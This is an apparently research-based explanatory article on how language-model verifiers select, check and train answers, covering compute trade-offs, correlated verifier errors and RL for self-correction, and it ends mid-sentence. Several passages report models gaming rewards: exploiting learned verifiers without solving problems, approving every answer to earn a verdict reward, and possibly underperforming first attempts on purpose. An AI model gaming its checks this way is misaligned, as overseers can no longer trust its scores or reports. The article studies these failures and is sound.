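A verifier compared two solutions to a database task, only one of them correct, 100 times. With whole-number scores out of 5, the correct solution scored higher 12 times and tied 88 times. With averages on a 20-point scale, it scored higher 77 times and lower 23 times. Breaking the original ties at random would have put the correct solution ahead about 56 times, so the averages contain useful information, but they also turn some ties into errors. Repeating the evaluation and adding criteria each improved accuracy by a few percentage points. Across many pairs, a single evaluation ranked 74.7 percent correctly, while 16 evaluations ranked about 77.5 percent correctly.

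A verifier can also compare candidates in pairs. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models judged their own solutions better in pairs than one at a time, with gains of up to 10 percent in final accuracy on code and mathematics. However, comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare every candidate with the leaders from this round. With three leaders, 20 candidates need 74 comparisons in total.

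On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1 percent of the tasks in one attempt. When the older Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as verifier and chose among five attempts, the figure rose to 86.5 percent, a gain of about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. A perfect choice, one that picked a correct attempt whenever there was one, would have given 92.1 percent, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported faults in real software, the system chose among three attempts, each from a different model. It solved 78.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 76.8 percent for the best of the three models alone and 84.4 percent for a perfect choice.

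A single score is hard to get right when a question has many conditions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, divide such questions into parts for agents that search the web. Suppose the question asks for a chemist who was born in Ghent, emigrated to the United States and invented an early plastic. FineVerify would proceed as follows:

1. The model turns the question into a list of sub-questions, one for each condition.
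2. It searches the web and proposes an answer.
3. Acting as verifier, it looks for evidence on each sub-question and marks it supported, contradicted or not found.
4. The answer's score is the share of sub-questions marked supported. If all are, the system stops. Otherwise it proposes another answer, up to a set limit, and returns the highest-scoring one.

A chemist from Ghent who emigrated but never worked on plastics would score two thirds. With four attempts, FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four sets of search questions from 59.2 to 67.4 percent, and Gemini-3-flash's from 71.3 to 76.9 percent. But giving each model all four answers and asking it to write a final one did nearly as well, at 66.3 and 76.8 percent.

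The difference grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 49.5 percent with one attempt to 70.0 percent with 16. Majority voting hardly improved, because the right answer often appeared only once or twice among many plausible wrong ones. The researchers had used FineVerify to look for errors in the answer key for these 200 questions and then corrected them. This could favour their method slightly, though they also report results on questions they left unchanged.

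When GPT-5-mini made four attempts at each BrowseComp-Plus question, the main difficulty was producing a right answer rather than choosing one. If at least one of the four answers was right, FineVerify chose a right one 99.2 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 60.5 percent, which implies that all four answers were wrong for about 39 percent of the questions.

### More candidates or better checks?

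Interest in this trade-off grew in 2024, when several studies examined how far extra computation at answer time could replace a larger model. According to Singhi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that many samples from a small model can beat a larger model using the same amount of computation, and Snell and colleagues found that the benefit of extra computation depends strongly on the difficulty of the problem. Studies of verifiers often compared methods using the same number of solutions, without counting the computation needed to check them.

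Singhi and colleagues count that cost. If a system writes $S$ solutions and $V$ critiques of each, and a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total is proportional to

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

With $\lambda = 2$ for the trained verifier, each critique takes twice as much computation as a solution, so 16 solutions with four critiques each take as much as 144 solutions with none. At an equal number of solutions, the verifier easily beat a majority vote. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed 8 times as much computation with the verifier as with the vote to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8 percent. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed 4 times as much to match the vote and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5 percent. The verifier helped most on hard problems.

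The vote stops improving after about 128 solutions, which is why checking eventually wins. Singhi and colleagues estimated how a system should then divide a growing budget:

$$S_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, it should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

A fast scoring verifier leaves nearly the whole compute budget for writing solutions. In the experiments of Montgomery and colleagues, writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about 24 minutes on one processor. Scoring them took under two seconds, while a generative verifier took a further 57 minutes to write two critiques of each. Combined with voting, the scoring verifier was ahead of the generative one at all budgets under 22.5 minutes. Its largest lead was 15.3 percentage points, at 13.8 minutes. By the researchers'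 timings, the generative method could handle only one or two solutions in that time, so it had almost nothing to choose from, while the scoring method could handle about 16. With two more minutes, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

Cheap and expensive verifiers can also work together, with the cheap one deciding which candidates deserve a closer look. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the best policy for a system that must keep going until a candidate passes the expensive check. Let $c_{\text{gen}}$ be the cost of writing and scoring a candidate, $c_{\text{ver}}$ the cost of the expensive check, and $h(r)$ the chance that a candidate with cheap score $r$ passes it. The system should check a candidate only if $h(r)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which solves

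$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(r) - \tau,\, 0)\big] = \tau\, c_{\text{gen}}$$

The expected total cost is then $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$. Suppose generating a candidate costs 1 unit and checking it costs 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50 percent chance of passing, and the rest have a 2 percent chance. The threshold $\tau$ is then 0.25, so the system should check only the high scorers, at an expected total cost of 40. Checking every candidate would cost about 162.

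In practice $h$ is unknown, so Dughmi and colleagues' method starts with a few candidates and checks, then roughly doubles its effort each round until a candidate passes. It assumes only that a higher-scoring candidate is never less likely to pass. On competition mathematics it took 2.9 times less effort than the most efficient fixed plan with the same success rate, and on programming problems 5.5 times less. These figures cover only problems for which at least one sampled solution was correct. The check that candidates had to pass was an answer key or a hidden set of tests, which a system answering a new question wouldn't have.

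Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBa*, tested a similar approach with fallible verifiers. Their system samples two solutions and has an 8-billion-parameter model judge them. If the solutions agree and the judge is confident, it stops. Otherwise it samples up to eight and sends the best four to a 14-billion-parameter verifier. Across five sets of mathematics and logic problems, the system averaged 85.13 percent accuracy, against 85.12 percent for a majority vote over 16 solutions, and used 58.9 percent less computation, measured in tokens weighted by model size. It used only 18 percent less than a vote over eight solutions, which reached 84.53 percent. When the researchers compared results problem by problem, the 16-solution vote was slightly ahead.

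Sometimes the best use of extra computation is a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. With up to 4,096 tokens per problem, the model solved 59.0 percent. Adding a second pass that checked selected answers raised this to 76.3 percent, at an average of 7,104 tokens per problem. Raising the first limit to 8,192 tokens, with no second pass, gave 76.0 percent at an average of 5,124 tokens. Many of the original failures were solutions cut off by the token limit, so the second pass was often finishing solutions instead of checking them.

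## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Best-of-N sampling, weighted votes and beam search all rely on a verifier, and most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Beyond a certain point, drawing more samples can't make up for these errors.

### The limit set by false acceptance

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers to a question is correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. Of all the answers, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

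$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If 10% of a model's answers are correct ($p = 0.1$), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers ($t = 0.9$) and 10% of wrong ones ($f = 0.1$), then 9% of all answers are correct and accepted, and another 9% are wrong and accepted. Only half of the accepted answers are therefore correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted answer is still wrong half the time.

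Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system returns a correct answer if it draws $N$ samples and picks at random among the accepted ones:

$$\frac{pt}{s}\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is 0.18 in the example. The chance of success is 9 percent with one sample, 43 percent with ten and 49 percent with 20, and it never passes 50 percent. Yet the chance that at least one of 20 samples is correct is 88 percent. The verifier's accepted answers are less reliable on harder questions. With the same verifier, about 90 percent of accepted answers would be correct if $p$ were 0.5, but only 8 percent if $p$ were 0.01.

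False rejections do less harm when a system can keep trying. A formal proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a system that uses one can make up for rejected correct proofs by generating more, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out. False rejections do more harm when a system has few attempts. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs faults in real software and had only one attempt. Requiring a verifier's approval lowered the share of faults it fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected some good repairs and the agent could not try again.

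The rate $f$ also depends on which model wrote the answers. In data from 17 older models, the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Stronger models' wrong programs are probably closer to being right. A developer who switches to a better generator therefore needs to measure the verifier's errors again.

### Why shared errors matter more than the average

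A stricter system returns an answer only if several checks all accept it. If the checks make independent errors, their acceptance rates multiply. Three checks all accept 0.9³ = 72.9 percent of correct answers and 0.1³ = 0.1 percent of wrong ones, so about 99 percent of the accepted answers are correct.

Now suppose 5 percent of wrong answers pass every check, and the rest pass each check about 5.3 percent of the time. A single check still accepts 10 percent of wrong answers on average, but three checks now raise the share of correct answers only to 0.62.

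| Checks that must all accept | Share correct, independent errors | Share correct, 5% of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When checks share errors, two checks work best. Some wrong answers pass every check, and these make up half of the wrong answers left after one check and 95 percent of those left after two. Further checks remove almost no wrong answers, but each still rejects a tenth of the correct ones.

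Han (2026) works out the general case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. If each wrong answer has its own chance $\alpha$ of passing a check, the share that passes $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$, which is larger than the $k$-th power of the average $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ varies. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are correct, a check accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, ten checks would let through about 6 wrong answers per million accepted. Han's model gives 18,000 per million, even though Han assumes here that the checks never reject a correct answer.

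Real verifiers often make the same errors. Iyengar used public data in which eight language models judged a Llama model's answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The system's final answers were hardly more accurate. On graduate-level science questions, however, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and final accuracy rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to give the verdict that most judges favor, so it makes accepting a wrong answer more likely when most judges mistake that answer for a correct one.

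### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Many learned verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. We can treat the score as the answer's true quality plus a random error. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer tends to pick one with a large positive error, and that error is likely to be larger when there are more candidates. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

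Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate the effect for beam search. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $n$ errors averages roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. (This runs high for small $n$: the exact averages are about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates and $2.5\sigma$ for 100.) Suppose that one candidate is correct and its true quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$. The luckiest wrong candidate is then expected to overtake it once the number of candidates exceeds about

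$$1 + \exp\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The limit is about 8 candidates when the advantage is twice the noise and about 91 when it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows much more search.

This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that only one candidate is correct. If the generator keeps producing correct answers at the same rate, a larger pool contains more of them, and some of those also score high by chance. Iyengar shows that best-of-N accuracy then approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. If all scores had the same normally distributed noise, that share would approach 100 percent. Heavy search therefore causes a lasting loss of accuracy when some kinds of wrong answer score higher than almost any correct one. Whether this happens can vary by subject, even with the same verifier. In Iyengar's data,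 choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on mathematics, well above selection by a judge's verdict. On the science questions it gave about 43 percent, while a single judge's verdict gave 46 to 49 percent.

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using either a trained process verifier or the generator's own perplexity as the scorer. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. At the widest setting, where the system chose among 16 candidates at each step, the process verifier raised the accuracy of all three generators by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. Perplexity left one generator's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

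### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Beam search discards partial solutions permanently, so a verifier's mistake can eliminate every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

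On school word problems, search guided by a process verifier led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. With 16 solutions each, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. The search fell behind even though it used more computation per finished solution, since it wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

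Yu and colleagues traced the failures of a second kind of search, which is guided by a verifier's estimates of whether a partial solution will lead to a right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, the generator had produced a partial solution that could still succeed, but the verifier had ranked all such solutions too low to keep. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised the rate of keeping a usable one by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On the harder problems, choosing almost uniformly at random worked about as well as any other setting, which suggests the scores carried little information there.

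Coverage matters most when a reliable check, such as a proof checker, is used to select the final answer. When a system must return one answer without such a check, guided search can still perform better, as Wang and colleagues' value-guided search did with a small generator.

### An example from robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At each decision, the model proposed $N$ short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier's simulation, such as making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

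With that error, on the hardest set of tasks involving human safety, the robot completed 82 percent of its attempts safely when $N$ was 30 and 70 percent when $N$ was 75. Safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. The robot made 50 attempts at each setting, so safe completions fell by only six, which could be due to chance. The researchers also highlighted this group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, raising $N$ from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an error-free verifier, it rose to 49.8 percent.

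The individual decisions give better evidence of over-optimisation. Khattar and colleagues saved sets of 75 proposed movements and had a verifier with noisy position estimates choose the best one it predicted to be safe, first from 5 proposals and then from larger numbers. The number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Part of the rise may be because the count left out decisions where the verifier predicted that no proposal was safe, which become rarer as the number of proposals grows. A safety filter based on the verifier's predictions can't remove the unsafe choices, since the verifier predicted that they were safe.

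Picking at random among the high-scoring proposals, instead of always taking the top one, raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points for two of the three kinds of error and by 1 point for the third. These are the best results from several settings the researchers tried on the same tasks. Reweighting the safety and progress scores helped a lot on the human-safety tasks but worsened the overall results for one kind of error.

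### How small errors compound along a solution

A process verifier checks a solution many times, so even a low error rate can add up. If it keeps a usable partial solution 98 percent of the time at each check, and its errors are independent, that solution passes 50 checks in a row only 36 percent of the time.

Small errors in a verifier's scores can also compound. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where any string without a *c* is correct. Suppose the verifier overrates partial strings that end in *a* by 10 percent and scores all others accurately. If the system chooses each letter in proportion to these scores, it picks *a* 1.1 times as often as *b*. Over 100 letters, it becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely to write all *a*'s as all *b*'s. All of its strings are correct, but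 they are a very skewed sample of the correct ones. On a real problem, a similar skew could concentrate the search on one type of solution.

Rohatgi and colleagues limit the damage by letting the system go back. Their method, VGB, works like this:

1. Each possible next step gets a weight, which is the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the solution with the step added.
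2. Removing the latest step gets a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial solution.
3. With probability one half, the system stays where it is (a device that the mathematical guarantee requires). Otherwise it picks one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights.
4. The system repeats this until it reaches a complete solution.

Suppose the current partial solution has a score of 0.3. If the possible next steps have a total weight of 0.3, the system is equally likely to go forward or back when it moves. If their total weight is only 0.1, the verifier has probably overrated the current solution, and the system goes back with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent, when it moves. An inflated score makes the system enter a partial solution more often but also leave it more often, and the two effects cancel.

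The method samples correct answers in nearly the right proportions, however long the solutions are, if the scores are never off by more than a fixed factor and the system can check finished answers exactly. Longer solutions take much more computation, because the number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length, or with the square in a refined version. The experiments used small tasks, such as completing sequences of brackets and writing test cases for a Python function with a model of half a billion parameters. On the Python task, the method matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths more closely than ordinary step-by-step sampling did, but two other measures showed no clear difference. The experiments did not test whether the amount of computation is practical for long chains of thought.

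### Random steering followed by a vote

A cheaper way to rely less on any single score is to combine random steering with voting. In Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, the generator proposes one next step at a time. One verifier estimates the chance $V$ that the step is correct, and another estimates the chance $Q$ that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with probability

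$$(V \times Q)^{\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes it stricter. With $\alpha = 5$, it accepts a step 59 percent of the time if $V \times Q$ is 0.9, and 3 percent of the time if it is 0.5. After five rejections, it chooses among the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions separately in this way and takes a plain majority vote. The verifiers influence which solutions exist, but one inflated score can't decide the answer.

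The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic problems for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column gives the estimated computation for one competition mathematics problem, in trillions of operations.

| Method | Accuracy (percent) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9 | 2 |
| Beam search on step scores | 46.0 | 339 |
| Majority vote over 25 solutions | 56.2 | 45 |
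| Weighted vote over 25 solutions | 59.4 | 253 |
| Beam search on $Q$, then a vote | 60.7 | 217 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 63.1 | 290 |

The verifiers were trained on mathematics problems. On similar problems, beam search guided by the verifiers' scores for each step raised accuracy from 70.6 to 77.4 percent. But on science questions, it lowered accuracy from 56.0 to 44.8 percent while using about 160 times as much computation as a single attempt.

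The advantage of random steering itself is modest. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave beam search both scores and ended it with a vote, it reached 60.8 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for random steering. The 63.1 percent is also the best result from four values of $\alpha$. With the same computation, a plain majority vote could have used about 160 solutions instead of 25, though the accuracy of voting tends to level off as solutions are added.

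### Verifiers with different blind spots

Random choices and votes don't remove an error that every check shares. In the earlier example, two checks with the same blind spot raised the share of correct answers to 0.63, while two with unrelated errors would raise it to 0.90. Han therefore recommends changing the kind of check, such as by using another model family or a tool, rather than repeating the same one.

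Different model families are less independent than they might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes they were worth as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost none. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent.

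These figures may overstate the problem for mathematics or code. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible alternative. Lu and colleagues found that models check answers from other model families better than their own. Using a verifier from a different family seems worthwhile, as does adding tools that supply new information.

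### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Voting on answers requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is rarely practical for proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, instead run several checks on one proof and reject it if any check reports an error. This helps catch errors that are easy to miss. If each check has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of 12 will notice it 99 percent of the time, but a majority almost never will. In their preliminary tests, majority voting hardly improved verification.

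The best version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini caught about 82 percent of the flawed proofs with up to seven checks per proof, compared with about 66 percent with a single check. But it also accepted fewer of the proofs that the graders had marked correct, 85 percent instead of 92.

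Some of those extra rejections were justified. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the graders had accepted. Nine contained serious errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor flaws, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A strict rule therefore needs a verifier whose objections are usually sound, or it will discard more good proofs than bad ones.

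Huang and colleagues also used the checks to guide revisions of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 of 42 points without the checks, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof and 22 with checks of progressively smaller parts. Checking progressively smaller parts used a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks but almost eight times as many as answering directly. Seven of the nine points gained came from one problem, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

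## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to check itself?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier's judgements shape the model's lasting behaviour, including whether it checks its answers. The verifier's mistakes can therefore affect later answers, whereas a mistake made during a search affects only the question being answered.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

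A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round works like this:

1. The developers give the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that they differ.
3. An automatic verifier compares each final answer with the answer key and gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
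4. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
5. Training makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and the tokens of below-average solutions less likely.

The quantity in step 4 is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a Game of 24 puzzle and only the last is right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude, so if three of the four had been right, each of those would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

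GRPO also limits the size of each update. For a token whose probability has changed by a factor $\rho$ since the model wrote the solution, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a correct solution stops increasing the training objective once that probability is 20 percent above its old value. Many developers also penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

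If all the solutions in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the chance of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single solution is right and $G$ is the number of solutions in the group. For a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 gives no signal 85 percent of the time. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 46 percent of one set of competition problems and 83 percent of a harder set. After one pass of training, those shares had fallen only to 40 and 78 percent. Agrawal and colleagues use a process verifier's step scores when every solution in a group is wrong, and the answer key otherwise. They report that this improved average accuracy by about 20 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model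 and 12 percent for one with 7 billion.

### Checking that nobody demonstrated

The advantage applies to the whole solution, including any passage in which the model checks its work. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem include a check, and that 50 percent of these are correct, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The average is then 40 percent and the standard deviation is 0.49. In a large group, solutions with a check have an average advantage of (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.49, or about +0.2, and solutions without one have an average advantage of about −0.2. Training therefore makes checking more common, although nobody has shown the model an example of checking or rewarded it directly for checking.

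If solutions with a check are correct no more often than those without one, their average advantage is zero, and training doesn't push the model to check more or less often. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't penalize extra tokens, and it reinforces a useless check in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. This may be one reason why reasoning models write so many checks that only confirm an earlier result.

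*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known account of such training. The company DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only to continue text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. It instructed the model to reason before answering, but didn't specify how to reason. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked the answers against an answer key or by running test cases. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. It avoided learned verifiers on these tasks because it had seen models find ways to get high scores from such verifiers without solving the problem.

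The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME competition with a single attempt per problem. Its solutions grew longer throughout training, and both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the token limit. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often in its reflections. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over.

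DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model developed by itself. The evidence is weaker than the accuracy gain might suggest, because many things about the model changed at once and the count of "wait" doesn't show how often a reflection corrected anything. The model's earlier training also included a huge amount of human writing, some of which presumably shows people changing their minds. DeepSeek-R1, the model the company released for general use, did learn from demonstrations. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning.

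### The habits a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting point matters. They trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the number game Countdown. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, because it was more stable. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's solutions became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Llama.

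The researchers used another model to identify four habits in the solutions: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama did. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more often, while both habits stayed rare in Llama throughout.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of training, before reinforcement learning, on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. When these solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Training on examples with an empty chain of thought, or with placeholder tokens matching the length of the real reasoning, left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone didn't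 help.

The researchers also made a set of solutions that contained verification and backtracking but all ended in wrong answers. Llama did just as well after training on these. It seems to have needed the examples only to learn the form of a check, and to have learned from the rewards which checks led to right answers. Kang and colleagues similarly found that the share of successful corrections in training examples made no difference to how often a model corrected itself.

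When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Qwen later stopped writing out whether each attempt had worked. Early in training it would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high", but by the end it just tried combinations until one reached the target. So a fall in written verification during training doesn't necessarily mean that the model checks less.

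The practice examples all came from Countdown, whose answers are unusually easy to check. In a second experiment with broader material, Gandhi and colleagues picked out mathematical web pages that contained the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then matched Qwen on Countdown, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little. Both models were small, though, and the researchers tested the outcome only on Countdown.

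### Rewarding a better second attempt

Developers can also reward correction directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to improve its answer on a second attempt without being told whether the first was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse after reviewing its answers, solving 41.4 percent of a set of competition problems, down from 52.6 percent on the first attempt.

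The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of correction. The researchers tried two kinds of examples: the model's own successful revisions, and wrong solutions paired with right ones to the same problem. The table compares these with SCoRe, the method they eventually developed. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
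|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Wrong and right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for the weak results of fine-tuning. The first is distribution shift: the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes and worse at correcting its own. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then barely change it. When the researchers added pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes, the model scored 55.0 percent on both attempts.

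Reinforcement learning takes care of distribution shift because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. It doesn't prevent collapse. A model that perfects its first answer and then copies it earns as much on the training problems as one that learns to correct itself, and the researchers found that ordinary training on the second attempt ended in copying. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

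1. The model earns rewards only for its second attempt, with a heavy penalty if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. It can then improve its score only by revising.
2. The model earns rewards for both attempts. The second also gets a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two answers and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1.

With $\alpha = 2$, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −2 for making a right one wrong. First-attempt accuracy rose, although such a bonus could in principle encourage deliberately bad first attempts.

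Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The fix rate rose by only about 5 points. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts, with no practice in revision, reached 61.8 percent on its first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better, and it required writing two solutions. The gain was larger in programming, where the second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 percent.

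### Rewarding correct judgements

The same answer key can also be used to grade a model's judgments of its own work. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, in which the model solves problems and then critiques the solutions it has just written. An outcome verifier rewards both tasks, and both contribute to the same update. Liu and colleagues report that the model became more accurate at mathematics and checked its work more often and more accurately while reasoning.

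A simple reward for verdicts is 1 when the model's "Yes" or "No" agrees with the answer key and 0 when it doesn't. As the model improves, however, most of its solutions become correct, and it can earn nearly full marks by approving everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, found that this reward worked badly and replaced it with

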